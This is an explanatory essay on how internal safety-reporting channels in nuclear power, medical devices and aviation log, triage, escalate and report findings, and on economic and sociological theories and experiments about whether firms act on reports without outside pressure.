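# How internal safety-reporting channels escalate findings, and how far they depend on outside pressure

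## How a safety report is logged, investigated and passed upward

An internal reporting channel is any route within an organisation that lets a person or a monitoring tool record a safety concern and send it to someone who must answer it. US law requires nuclear plants, airlines, aircraft makers and medical device companies to run such channels, and companies that train advanced AI systems have begun to build their own. The channel may be a web form, a hotline, a complaints desk or a control-room logbook. The steps are much the same in each case. Someone logs the concern, someone sorts it by severity (triage), an investigator looks for the cause, a manager assigns a fix, and some months later somebody checks whether the fix worked. During this process, the organisation may reply to the person who raised the concern and may have to tell a regulator.

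Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority, up to the person who can stop the activity or notify outsiders. Most reports never need it. A maintenance crew, for example, can tighten a loose handrail the same afternoon. Escalation matters when the fix costs money, halts production or embarrasses somebody, and when the person who found the problem has no power to order the fix. People disagree about whether a well-run company acts on these reports unprompted or only under outside pressure, which here covers inspection, legal duty, penalties, lawsuits and press attention.

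### The rules in three industries

US nuclear plants must follow Criterion XVI of Appendix B to part 50 of title 10 of the federal rules. Appendix B sets minimum quality assurance requirements for safety-related equipment, and CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, a copy checked in August 2026, shows it still in the rules. Criterion XVI, as reproduced in NRC (2009) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants, requires a plant to promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", including failures, malfunctions, deviations and defective material. If the condition is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat, document both and report them to "appropriate levels of management". The duty to escalate therefore depends on whether a condition is "significant".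 The criterion does not define that word, and each plant writes its own procedure for deciding what counts.

A revised regulation for medical device makers, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how it inspects manufacturers the same day, according to FDA's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*. The regulation is short because it takes most of its content from an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, which it makes binding. The federal text, in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of its rules), adds detailed requirements for complaint records. The standard covers corrective action, and requires the manufacturer to find the cause of a problem and review whether the remedy worked. Breaking any applicable requirement makes a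 device "adulterated" in law and exposes both the device and the people responsible to regulatory action.

Aviation rules require companies to look for hazards before anything has broken or anyone has complained. Part 5 of title 14, in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, requires a formal, organisation-wide system for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking that precautions work. Airlines must already comply. Existing charter and air-tour operators have until 28 May 2027, as do most existing companies that hold both the design and production approvals for the same product.

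Part 5 is also the most explicit of these texts about who decides. Every company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over operations, controls the money and the staff, and is ultimately responsible for safety performance. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, whereas Criterion XVI refers only to "appropriate levels".

### From intake to the check on the fix

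The person who first decides whether to record a concern is usually junior, such as a technician, a pilot or an agent on a complaints line. The device rule requires records of any complaint that a device, its labelling or its packaging may have failed to meet specifications. Suppose a nurse phones to say that an infusion pump stopped overnight, and the agent notes that the ward forgot to charge it. If the agent files the call as a training question, the company has no complaint to investigate. Under FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, even makers of simple devices that are exempt from the manufacturing rules must keep complaint files. In aviation, the company's safety policy must define what employees have to report. Concerns dropped at intake never enter the log, so researchers who later rely on it cannot count them.

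At triage, a supervisor or screening committee assigns a severity class, which determines who investigates and how quickly. Reports stall here when the screener underrates them or merges them with older ones. A device maker need not investigate a complaint if it has already investigated a similar one and records its justification. This is sensible for repeated reports of the same broken clip, but a new fault with a familiar symptom can also be treated as already investigated, and only someone who reads the justification sceptically will notice.

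The investigator often works in the department that runs the equipment, because the people there understand it. They also have the most to lose from some of the possible findings. A finding of operator error closes the file quickly and raises no question about design, staffing or schedule. Federal rules partly constrain nuclear plants on this point when an event is serious enough to need a written report to the NRC. Part 50, in the eCFR, requires that report to give the cause of each component failure or personnel error "if known", along with the failure mode, its effect and the corrective action taken or planned.

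Then a manager with a budget decides what to do. Part 5 requires the company to judge, before it introduces a precaution, whether the remaining risk will be acceptable. A manager at the right level may also accept the risk as it stands. That is a legitimate outcome, unlike leaving a report in a queue until it is forgotten, though the equipment stays the same in both cases. Queues are a problem in programmes that log everything, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, has worked on it in two ways. NEI's *Corrective Action Processes for New Nuclear Power Plants During Construction* (2009), a draft guide to meeting Criterion XVI, calls good documentation of problems and fixes "imperative". A later bulletin, NEI's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program*, offers greater efficiency by cutting some administrative requirements. Less paperwork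 may give engineers more time for serious reports, but it may equally remove records that would have revealed a pattern.

Checking whether a fix worked is the step most easily done only on paper. A company can mark an action complete once it has rewritten a procedure or raised a work order, even if the fault comes back. Part 5 makes this harder by requiring the company to assess whether its precautions are effective, with reviews by the accountable executive. If the company finds that a precaution is ineffective, it must run the risk process again. It must keep records of this work for at least five years. Nuclear plants have a separate maintenance rule with a similar effect. Each plant sets performance goals for its equipment, monitors against them, and must take corrective action when equipment misses a goal. It must evaluate the goals and the monitoring at least once every refuelling cycle,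 and never more than 24 months apart.

The rules are weakest on replies to the person who reported. The device regulation requires a record of "any reply to the complainant" but does not itself require a reply. Part 5 requires a company to explain to employees why it has taken safety actions and changed procedures, but it owes this explanation to the workforce in general, not to the individual who reported. Criterion XVI has no such provision. The omission matters because the reporter is often the only person able to see that the company fixed the wrong thing, and has no occasion to object if the company never replies.

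Part 5 requires a company that finds a hazard to notify any "interfacing person" that could deal with it or reduce the risk. An interfacing person is an outside party that contributes to the safety of the company's products or services. For instance, an airline that finds a dangerous layout at an airport would have to tell whoever could change it.

### When the regulator must hear

Companies notify the regulator without waiting for this sequence to end. In nuclear power, notice can come within the hour, long before anyone knows the cause. The nuclear entries below come from part 50 in the eCFR. The 30-day device deadline comes from the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, and the five-day deadline comes from the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

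| Industry | What triggers notice | Deadline | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Declared emergency | Immediately after state or local agencies, at most 1 hour | Declaration |
| Nuclear | Authorised emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications | 1 hour | Occurrence |
| Nuclear | Shutdown that the technical specifications require; safety or environmental event with a planned news release | 4 hours | Occurrence |
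| Nuclear | Plant seriously degraded; condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours | Occurrence |
| Nuclear | Written event report with causes and corrective action | 60 days | Discovery |
| Devices | Reportable death, serious injury or malfunction | 30 calendar days | Company becomes aware |
| Devices | Event needing remedial action against an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, or event on which FDA has asked in writing | 5 work days | Company becomes aware |
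| Aviation (Part 5) | Summary of confidential employee reports, from firms with both design and production approval for a product | Every 6 months | Calendar |
| Aviation (Part 5) | A single hazard or incident | None in Part 5 | – |

Technical specifications are the operating limits attached to a plant's licence. Although the last row is empty, separate federal rules require airlines to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. For hazards less serious than the events those rules list, an airline's safety management system can operate without the regulator seeing each report, but the airline must show that the system meets regulatory requirements if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

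The last column of the table matters as much as the deadlines. Under the eCFR's *Medical Device Reporting*, a company becomes aware of a reportable event when an employee has acquired information that reasonably suggests one. The 30 days start then, even if the complaints department hasn't finished its triage and no vice-president has read the file. This gives a company a strong reason to move information quickly from the employees who take calls to those who decide what must be reported to FDA.

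A nuclear plant that plans a news release about an event affecting public health or safety must tell the NRC within four hours, so press attention, or the expectation of it, can itself start a reporting deadline. After the first call, the plant must immediately report any further deterioration and any information about "plant behavior that is not understood". The rule on lost safety functions exempts the failure of a single component if redundant equipment in the same system was available and able to do the job. This exemption spares the NRC calls about routine breakdowns, but it also leaves the first of two failures entirely to the plant's own corrective action system.

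Nuclear cyber security rules separate most clearly what a plant must report to the regulator from what it records internally. The eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* gives a plant one hour to notify the NRC after it discovers a cyberattack that has adversely affected safety functions. FindLaw's copy of the same rule allows eight hours to report signs that someone may be gathering intelligence or planning an attack. Weaknesses and failures in the plant's own cyber security programme are "recordable" events, which the plant does not phone in to the NRC but enters in its corrective action programme, where an inspector may read them later.

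Parts of the nuclear scheme may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a streamlined quality assurance appendix as an optional alternative to Appendix B. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes it as performance-based, with requirements graded to the equipment and, "when appropriate", no NRC oversight of suppliers. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (ISSSource, 2026), a September proposal would update the reporting of nonemergency events, clarify the reporting of defects and reduce routine record-keeping. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version of the July package, and 31 March 2027 for what appears to be the September one. Until then, the deadlines in the table still apply.

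### Who found the problem, and who knows their name

Findings reach a corrective action system from staff, monitoring and inspectors, and the source affects what happens next. A staff member who files a report can be questioned, thanked, ignored or punished, and may come back to ask what became of it. Monitoring data, such as a vibration reading or a trend in maintenance records, puts nobody's career at risk when it first appears, but it also has no author to follow it up. Someone must therefore decide in advance which readings call for action, as the nuclear maintenance rule requires plants to do. An inspector's finding is already known outside the organisation, and the inspector will probably return, so a manager who closes it without a fix takes an obvious risk.

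Part 5 requires companies to monitor and audit operations, investigate incidents, receive employee reports and look into hazard notices from external sources. Evidence that companies promptly fix what inspectors find is therefore of little use in judging how they handle reports from their own technicians. Device complaints complicate this further because most come from patients and hospitals, who are outsiders using an internal channel.

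Channels also differ in who learns the reporter's identity. In open reporting, everyone who handles the report can see the name. In confidential reporting, a few people know the name and keep it from everyone else, including the reporter's own managers. In anonymous reporting, nobody in the organisation knows it. People sometimes treat confidential and anonymous reporting as the same, but an investigator can put questions to a confidential reporter through whoever holds the name, for example to ask which valve was involved and on what day. An anonymous reporter can't be questioned or sent a reply unless the system provides a blind mailbox, so the investigator otherwise has only the text of the report. Anonymity therefore gives the strongest protection against reprisal but usually produces the weakest evidence, and in a small team the details of a report may still reveal who wrote it.

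US rules handle a reporter's identity differently depending on who is reporting. Part 5 requires a confidential system in which employees can report hazards and propose solutions "without concern of reprisal", except in organisations that consist of a single pilot. The device rule requires the company to record the complainant's name, address and telephone number for each complaint that it investigates or must report to FDA. A hospital that complains about a pump has little reason to fear reprisal from the manufacturer, which may need to contact the hospital to get the pump back.

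### Voluntary schemes that offer immunity

Confidentiality inside the company does not help a pilot who has broken a federal rule and fears the regulator, so voluntary schemes exist outside the company. In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of unsafe events. NASA analysts remove identifying details before adding each account to a database, and they issue alerts about hazards that need attention. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish the reporter, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

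A second protection applies if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The agency may still find that a violation took place, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes, or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

The regulator waives the penalty because the reporter is often both the only witness to the mistake and the person who made it. A pilot who descended through the wrong altitude and hit nothing has good reason to keep quiet if a report would bring a suspension, and the regulator then loses the information. It would seldom have caught the pilot anyway, so it gives up little by waiving the penalty. In return it learns about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. With enough of these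 reports it can see, for example, that a particular approach chart misleads pilots. The exclusions keep the scheme from protecting deliberate or repeated violations.

The immunity covers only the FAA's penalties. It does not require an employer to do anything, and because NASA removes the names, the employer may never learn that one of its crews filed the report. A report can therefore enter the national database and help other airlines without being escalated within the company where the problem arose.

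### One report in a severity matrix

How far a report rises within a company depends mostly on its class. Part 5 defines risk as the composite of the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's potential effect, and companies commonly turn such a definition into a grid. The following example uses an invented nuclear plant, with invented scales and thresholds. Severity runs from 1 (no effect on safety) to 5 (possible release of radioactive material beyond the site). Likelihood runs from 1 (not credible) through 3 (possible in the life of the plant) and 4 (likely within five years) to 5 (expected within a year). The screening committee multiplies the two numbers.

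| Severity | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 C | 10 B | 15 A | 20 A | 25 A |
| 4 | 4 C | 8 B | 12 B | 16 A | 20 A |
| 3 | 3 C | 6 C | 9 B | 12 B | 15 A |
| 2 | 2 C | 4 C | 6 C | 8 B | 10 B |
| 1 | 1 C | 2 C | 3 C | 4 C | 5 C |

A class A report goes by name to the general manager within a day, and a team investigates the root cause. A class B report goes to a department head, and one engineer writes a short note on the probable cause. The crew that receives a class C report fixes the fault and closes the file.

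During a monthly test, a technician notices a hot bearing on one of the two pumps that cool the reactor after shutdown. The pump passes, but the bearing's temperature has risen in each of the last three tests. She rates the severity at 4 because the plant depends on these pumps, and she rates the likelihood that the pump will fail when needed at 4, which gives a score of 16 and puts the report in class A. At the screening meeting the next morning, an engineer points out that pumps of this model have run at the plant for eleven years without a failure. The committee lowers the likelihood to 3, which reduces the score to 12 and moves the report to class B.

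Nobody has acted in bad faith, and the engineer's point is fair. But the general manager will see the report only as part of a total in a monthly chart of class B items, and no root-cause team will meet. The assigned engineer replaces the bearing, packs the new one with grease from the usual drum and closes the file. A root-cause team would have asked about the grease. If the store has issued the wrong grade for both pumps, and neither could run for as long as an emergency would require, a single cause has disabled both halves of a safety system. Part 50 would then require the plant to telephone the NRC within eight hours and send a written report within 60 days, but the plant will do neither because nobody has looked at the second pump. The grease problem would justify class A, but only a class A rating triggers the investigation that could find it.

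The grid's scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks does not give expected harm. If each step on either scale stood for a tenfold increase, a hazard at severity 5 and likelihood 2 would carry the same expected harm as one at severity 4 and likelihood 3, yet the first scores 10 and the second 12. In this plant both fall in class B, so the general manager is not told specifically about a possible release beyond the site as long as the committee thinks it unlikely. Estimates of likelihood have the least evidence behind them when the event is a rare disaster. One remedy is a severity trigger, a condition set in advance that makes escalation compulsory whatever the score. A plant could rule that any rising temperature trend on a safety pump goes to the general manager. The NRC's list of eight-hour events works the same way, because reporting them does not depend on an estimate of how likely the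 harm was.

### Reported, escalated, fixed

The question is whether an organisation acts on a finding from its own channel when no inspector, court or journalist is asking about it. Relevant studies measure different things but often describe them in the same words. Some measure whether people report a concern, others whether the concern reaches someone with the power to stop the activity, and others whether the hazard goes away. Improving one of these outcomes can leave the next unchanged or make it worse. For example, a hotline that doubles the number of reports may give screeners more than they can handle.

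In a hypothetical example, staff at two plants each notice 100 hazards that only a senior manager can fix. At the first plant, staff report 80 hazards, 10 of those reports reach a senior manager, and the plant fixes 8. At the second, staff report 30, 20 reach a senior manager, and the plant fixes 18. Counting log entries would make the first plant look far better, while comparing repair rates for the reports that reach senior managers, 80 and 90 per cent, would make the plants look much alike. Yet the second plant has fixed more than twice as many hazards. In practice, nobody knows how many hazards staff notice, because the ones they never mention aren't recorded.

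A log may record that a company fixed a fault in June but omit that an inspector asked about it in May. To distinguish prompted repairs from unprompted ones, a researcher needs to know when the finding entered the channel, when someone with authority decided to act, and when someone outside the company first asked about it.

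## Theory: why a firm may need outside pressure to act on its own reports

A firm pays the full cost of repairing a defect but bears only part of the harm if the defect causes an accident. Economists therefore expect firms to leave some reported defects unrepaired even when a repair would be worth more to society than it costs. The manager who decides this may be comparing the firm's costs, without being careless or dishonest.

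### The price of waiting

Suppose staff at a chemical firm log a worn valve that would cost 10 to replace. The valve has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would cost the firm 200. The firm's expected loss is therefore 4, so it puts off the repair. A failure would also cause 600 of damage to neighbours, who could not recover the money. Including their losses raises the expected loss to 16, which makes the repair worthwhile, but the neighbours bear 12 of that.

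If there is also a 20 per cent chance that an inspector finds the known, unrepaired valve and fines the firm 40, the expected fine is 8, which raises the total expected cost of waiting to 12. The firm now replaces the valve, even though its engineers have learned nothing new and an accident is no likelier than before. But if the chance of inspection drops below 15 per cent, waiting becomes cheaper again, so the firm might leave the valve in place if the regulator lost a little over a quarter of its inspectors.

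If the fine applies only to known defects, the firm can avoid it by not recording any. Leaving a worn valve in place costs the firm 4 if the valve is unlogged and 12 if it is logged, while a repair costs 10. The firm can keep defects off the record without anyone ordering a cover-up, by testing valves less often or telling the person at intake that wear is a housekeeping matter. Before the fine existed, the firm had no reason to prefer ignorance, because an unrepaired valve cost 4 whether or not anyone had logged it.

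A firm that investigates itself can be penalized for what it finds. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company paid for an expensive environmental review of its brewery and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed this, Colorado's health department sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations otherwise. Companies elsewhere feared the same treatment, and several states responded with a privilege that kept confidential self-audit documents out of court (*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 2004).

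### Charging less for a confession

Economists have mostly looked for ways to keep the fine while removing the incentive to stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount for confessing should be. In their model, a regulator examines each party with probability *p* and fines any violator it catches an amount *s*. Anyone who confesses pays a fixed amount *r* and is not examined. A violator who cares only about the average cost will confess whenever *r* is no greater than *ps*, the expected fine for staying silent.

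If the regulator sets *r* equal to *ps*, breaking the rule costs the same as before, so deterrence does not change. For the valve, *ps* is 20 per cent of 40, so a firm that reports the defect without repairing it should pay 8 for certain. Reporting and waiting then costs 12, the same as staying silent and waiting, and repairing the valve for 10 is still cheapest. The regulator also needs fewer inspections, because it can apply the 20 per cent rate only to firms that did not report. If 300 of 1,000 firms have violations and all 300 report them, it makes 140 visits instead of 200.

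Under the formula, the most a violator will volunteer to pay falls as *p* falls, and is zero if there are no inspections. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that actual discounts were often too small, and gave other reasons a firm might not report itself. It may underestimate the penalty, know that detection is unlikely in its own case, or not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

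Too deep a discount can let a firm report a defect without repairing it. If the regulator charged only 3 for a reported defect, the firm could report the valve, pay 3 and accept the expected accident loss of 4 instead of making the repair. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, show that where deterrence is already weak, discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. In a ProMarket article, they add that stock-based pay can push managers towards such misconduct.

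### Paying firms to look

The violator Kaplow and Shavell describe usually knows what it has done, but a company has to find out whether its employees have broken rules, and it can choose how hard to look. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines that choice under strict liability, where a company pays for its employees' wrongs whatever precautions it took. Monitoring saves the company money by deterring some wrongdoing, but it also costs the company money by exposing more of the wrongdoing that remains. Arlen and Kraakman call this second result a "perverse effect".

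The perverse effect can be the larger one, as an invented example shows. A company's staff commit ten violations a year, each causing harm of 10. One in ten comes to light, and the fine is 100, so the company expects to pay 100 a year, which equals the harm done. A monitoring programme would halve the violations but raise the share that comes to light to three in ten. Harm would fall to 50, but expected fines would rise to 150, so the company would refuse the programme even if it were free.

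Arlen and Kraakman's most widely applicable remedy is a "composite" regime, with high penalties that the law reduces for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that meets all these duties still pays a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, that is 10 divided by 0.3, or about 33 per detected violation. The company's expected bill is now 50 with monitoring and 100 without, so it will pay up to 50 for the programme, which equals the harm the programme prevents. Full immunity would also remove the perverse effect, but companies would then ignore the remaining harm and produce too much of whatever causes it.

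Employees may doubt a company's promise to investigate internal reports, because investigations cost money and happen after the wrong. A legal duty to investigate, backed by a penalty, can also give them more reason to believe that promise. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing, but they argue that the same basic structure suits accidents for which the law imposes strict liability.

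Pfaff and Sanchirico began with the ideal case, in which a regulator can tell whether a company has really looked for defects, though in practice it may not be able to. Looking leaves records that make detection more likely, so a firm that has not looked should face a larger fine to offset its lower chance of being caught. If the lack of a record cut the inspector's chance of finding the valve from 20 to 10 per cent, the fine for an unrecorded defect would have to be 80 instead of 40. The expected fine would then be 8 either way, so the firm could not reduce it by failing to look.

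They then proposed three signs that a regulator could use when it cannot observe whether a firm investigated. One is how it caught the firm. In their numerical example, the regulator catches 30 per cent of firms that investigated and 15 per cent of those that did not. It finds an incriminating internal document in 70 per cent of its cases against firms that investigated and in 20 per cent of its cases against the others. If the fine is four-thirds of the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there is none, both groups face an expected fine equal to the harm. The fine is lower with the document because its existence suggests that the firm investigated. (The article's text gives the smaller fine as one-third, but the sums balance only at four-thirds.)

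Disclosure can serve as another sign. The remaining proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty when the regulator finds a harm that the firm would have repaired if it had known about it. This punishes avoidable ignorance directly, but the regulator must know roughly what repairs cost.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose a simpler scheme. Under its 1995 policy, as Pfaff and Sanchirico describe it, EPA waived the part of a fine that reflects the gravity of the offence if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 10 days, corrected it within 60, prevented a repeat and cooperated. EPA still listed discovery, disclosure, correction and prevention as conditions in January 2021. The 1995 policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm, so firms could not earn this reduction by disclosing their most serious findings. Pfaff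 and Sanchirico also warned that firms might disclose minor violations to distract from worse ones.

### When the manager can tell who reported

A report usually starts with an employee, and the manager of the unit concerned may not want head office to hear it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a game between someone who can intervene, someone who may misbehave, and a potential whistleblower. The person who misbehaves can credibly threaten to retaliate if there is an intervention.

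Suppose head office investigates every unit that draws a complaint and no others. Concealing the complainant's name does little good if only one deputy could have known about the problem, because the manager will infer from the investigators' arrival that she complained. He warns her in advance that an investigation will end her career, so she keeps quiet and no investigators come. He loses nothing by making the threat, since he never has to carry it out, and head office sees a unit without complaints.

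Suppose that head office also investigates a quarter of the units that have drawn no complaint each year, choosing them by lot. To keep his threat believable, the manager must punish his deputy even after investigations she had nothing to do with. If losing her would leave him worse off by 40, the threat now leaves him worse off by 10 a year on average, and he will drop it if her silence is worth less than that to him. Head office's decisions depend less on complaints than before, yet it may receive more of them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a successful policy must blur the link between report and intervention. In this example, doing so wastes some investigations.

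A unit with no complaints may therefore be safe, or its manager may be intimidating staff into silence. According to the same paper, head office can still learn from reports it cannot verify if it allows for how its own policy affects who dares to report.

Heavier punishment can also make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an abuser with several potential victims. If conviction would ruin him, having abused one person makes him less willing to abuse another, so a victim has reason to doubt that the others have anything to report. Victims are more willing to report if they expect others to, and this motive to coordinate makes their reports a poor guide to what happened. One remedy is a smaller punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when witnesses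 risk retaliation and a court combines their accusations. These results apply only loosely to physical faults such as worn valves, because an engineer can check a valve without relying on the reporter's word.

### Warnings that nobody puts together

In these models, the people who ignore or suppress a warning know what they stand to gain. Sociologists of disaster such as Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan instead argue that warnings fail because the information is scattered and because people grow used to what they see every day. Warnings about the invented cooling pump in the previous section could fail this way, because the technician, the engineer and the store each held only one piece of the evidence. Each test the pump passed also made a warm bearing seem more normal. Nobody had described the danger to the general manager, so he never decided to accept it.

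The valve example shows how this explanation differs from the economic one. Suppose that the true chance of failure is 8 per cent, but the evidence is scattered across the files of three departments and the firm still believes 2 per cent. Its own expected loss is 16, so a repair at 10 would save it money even if no inspector ever came. A firm that knew the true risk would have a financial reason to make the repair, so a comparison of costs cannot explain its failure to do so. If one manager had read the whole warning, priced the repair and refused it, scattered information could not be the explanation. The two explanations can overlap, since a manager who expects the combined files to show that an expensive repair is needed has a reason not to bring them together.

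Blame makes scattered information harder to collect. *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation* (Etienne, 2015) reviews research linking blame to poor information exchange, a lack of learning and catastrophe. Studies of reporting inside organisations have generally been positive about anonymity or immunity for individual employees. Studies of companies reporting to regulators are less positive, and several suggest that immunity encouraged gaming and produced partial, carefully managed information. Results for individual employees may not hold for their employer, because a company has lawyers who can choose what to disclose.

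Etienne also discusses Joe Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident so that its members could discuss their performance away from outsiders. Rees judged the institute remarkably successful and credited this more to shared norms and its authority over members than to its secrecy. For any single plant, that authority is still outside pressure, though it comes from other nuclear companies rather than the government.

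### What should happen when pressure rises

The explanations lead to different expectations about reports and repairs.

| Why reports fail | Reports after pressure rises | Repairs after pressure rises | If pressure later falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs cost the firm more than waiting; fines cover every defect | More, if ignorance no longer saves money | More, mainly repairs the firm had judged too expensive | Repairs decline again |
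| Repairs cost the firm more than waiting; fines cover only recorded defects | Fewer | More for defects already on record, fewer for those the firm stops looking for | The reason to avoid records weakens |
| Managers intimidate reporters | Fewer if only a report can bring investigators; more if random checks give cover | Rise or fall with the reports | Threats become cheap again if random checks stop |
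| Information is scattered and people are used to the warning signs | Little change from fines alone, fewer if blame grows, more if inspectors connect the facts | More if someone connects the facts, including cheap repairs | Gains last as long as the new routines do |

An inspector can both threaten a fine and compare files that nobody in the firm had read together, so a rise in repairs after an inspection does not by itself show which of these led the firm to act. The kind of repair helps distinguish them. If the firm mostly makes expensive repairs that it had already priced and declined, the threat of a fine probably persuaded it to act. If it makes cheap repairs that would have saved it money all along, it had probably not understood its own reports.

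## Experiments on reporting lines and warning signs

Company logs don't include warnings that were lost, but experimenters can work around this gap by writing the warnings themselves or by asking comparable groups the same question in different ways. Researchers have used such designs to test company hotlines, people's reactions to near misses, and factory workers' willingness to report harassment.

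### Writing to the hotlines

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous concerns about accounting and auditing, which in effect obliged them to run hotlines. Companies also had a financial reason to run one, because a court could cut a company's fine by as much as 95 per cent if it had an effective compliance programme when the misconduct occurred. Outside pressure therefore helped to create these channels, but regulators did not usually check that they worked.

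For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes ran that check by sending four invented concerns to nearly 250 companies. According to an earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), he drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized firms in two stock indexes. Smaller firms are less likely to have a compliance department, so their hotlines may well be worse.

One message asked whether the company should let a city councillor, who might later influence a zoning decision, use its car park for his child's school. Another described staff holding back invoices. The other two concerned a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally and a manager who favoured staff who drank with a client, which disadvantaged an employee who abstained for religious reasons. Soltes asked each company what to do next, because the sender could see a reply but not an internal investigation. He sent the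 messages by web form or email, and tested phone lines separately by asking whether he could make an anonymous report.

Soltes met at least one obstacle at 49 companies, or 20 per cent of the sample. He could not test another 19, some of which kept their contact details behind a staff login. Of the 53 obstacles, 43 were on websites. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to the general page of a hotline contractor, whose staff would tell callers to ask their own employer for the right address. Emails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were dead. One company's email address for anonymous reports accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and say it was the right one.

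The 20 per cent figure includes both minor obstacles, such as a vague link that a persistent employee can get past, and serious ones, such as an email address that bounces messages. Only 16 of the 53 obstacles were of kinds that Soltes classed as effectively preventing a report, and a company with a broken website might still have had a working phone line. He thought neglect was a plausible cause, with hotlines that once worked decaying over time. Companies with weaker predicted financial controls had fewer obstacles. Companies with recent criminal convictions had slightly more, but they made up only 4 per cent of the sample, and the association disappeared when he counted only broken lines.

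A company with a broken reporting line may mistake the silence for good news. The intimidation model in the previous section gives one reason to distrust a unit that never complains, and the possibility of a broken line is another. A company can cheaply check that its line works by sending its own test reports. Soltes suggested that prosecutors also send test reports before giving a company credit for its hotline.

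Companies usually answered the messages that got through. They closed or left unanswered 64 of 638, about 10 per cent, within the study's two-week window. The first reply from a person took just under five days on average. This counts against the suspicion that most companies set up hotlines for legal cover and then ignore them.

The replies themselves are less reassuring. Forty-six companies ruled on the car park question without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies sent the invoice question to human resources, although one reply to the same message called the practice a form of financial fraud. Misfiling a report this way can keep it from reaching an accountant.

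Most companies asked for further details, which Soltes did not supply because he wanted to limit the legal risk and the burden on them. He therefore saw how companies received a concern and first replied, but almost nothing of what they did next, so a hotline whose reports were not properly investigated could still have passed his test. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. The manager said that before 2014 nobody adequately investigated the allegations that could have been pursued. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. The manager thought that a proper investigation of the first allegation might have limited the loss to $7,000.

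Soltes also reports that 83 per cent of people who took allegations to the whistleblower hotline of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had already raised them internally, according to the SEC. In most of these cases, then, the company had an earlier chance to act. The figure does not measure how often companies ignore internal reports, because employees whose companies dealt with the problem had little reason to contact the SEC.

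### Judging a narrow escape

A report can reach the right person and still fail because that person finds it reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer, even though luck helped avert the failure. They distinguish the risk managers feel from the statistical risk someone could calculate from the same facts.

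Dillon and Tinsley's experiments used scenarios from project management. In one, they gave participants data on past failures and added a paragraph about near misses for only one group. Across the experiments, people often regarded near misses as successes and then made riskier choices. However, participants were reading about a hazard on a screen, with no colleagues to argue with or budget to protect. The experiments show a tendency in individual judgement, which a screening committee might correct or reinforce.

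People are sometimes right to feel somewhat safer after an escape, because passing a test without any warning signs is mild evidence of safety. Suppose a pump is equally likely to be sound, with a 1 per cent chance of failing each monthly test, or worn, with a 20 per cent chance. Before the test, the overall chance of failure is 10.5 per cent. If the pump passes and nobody notices anything odd, the chance that it is worn falls from 50 to about 45 per cent, and the chance that it will fail the next test falls to 9.5 per cent.

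Now suppose the pump passes with a hot bearing, and that this happens in 60 per cent of the tests a worn pump passes but only 5 per cent of those a sound pump passes. The chance that the pump is worn rises to about 91 per cent, and the chance that it will fail the next test rises to 18 per cent. A committee told only that the pump passed will lower its estimate of the risk, even though the full result indicates a much higher risk.

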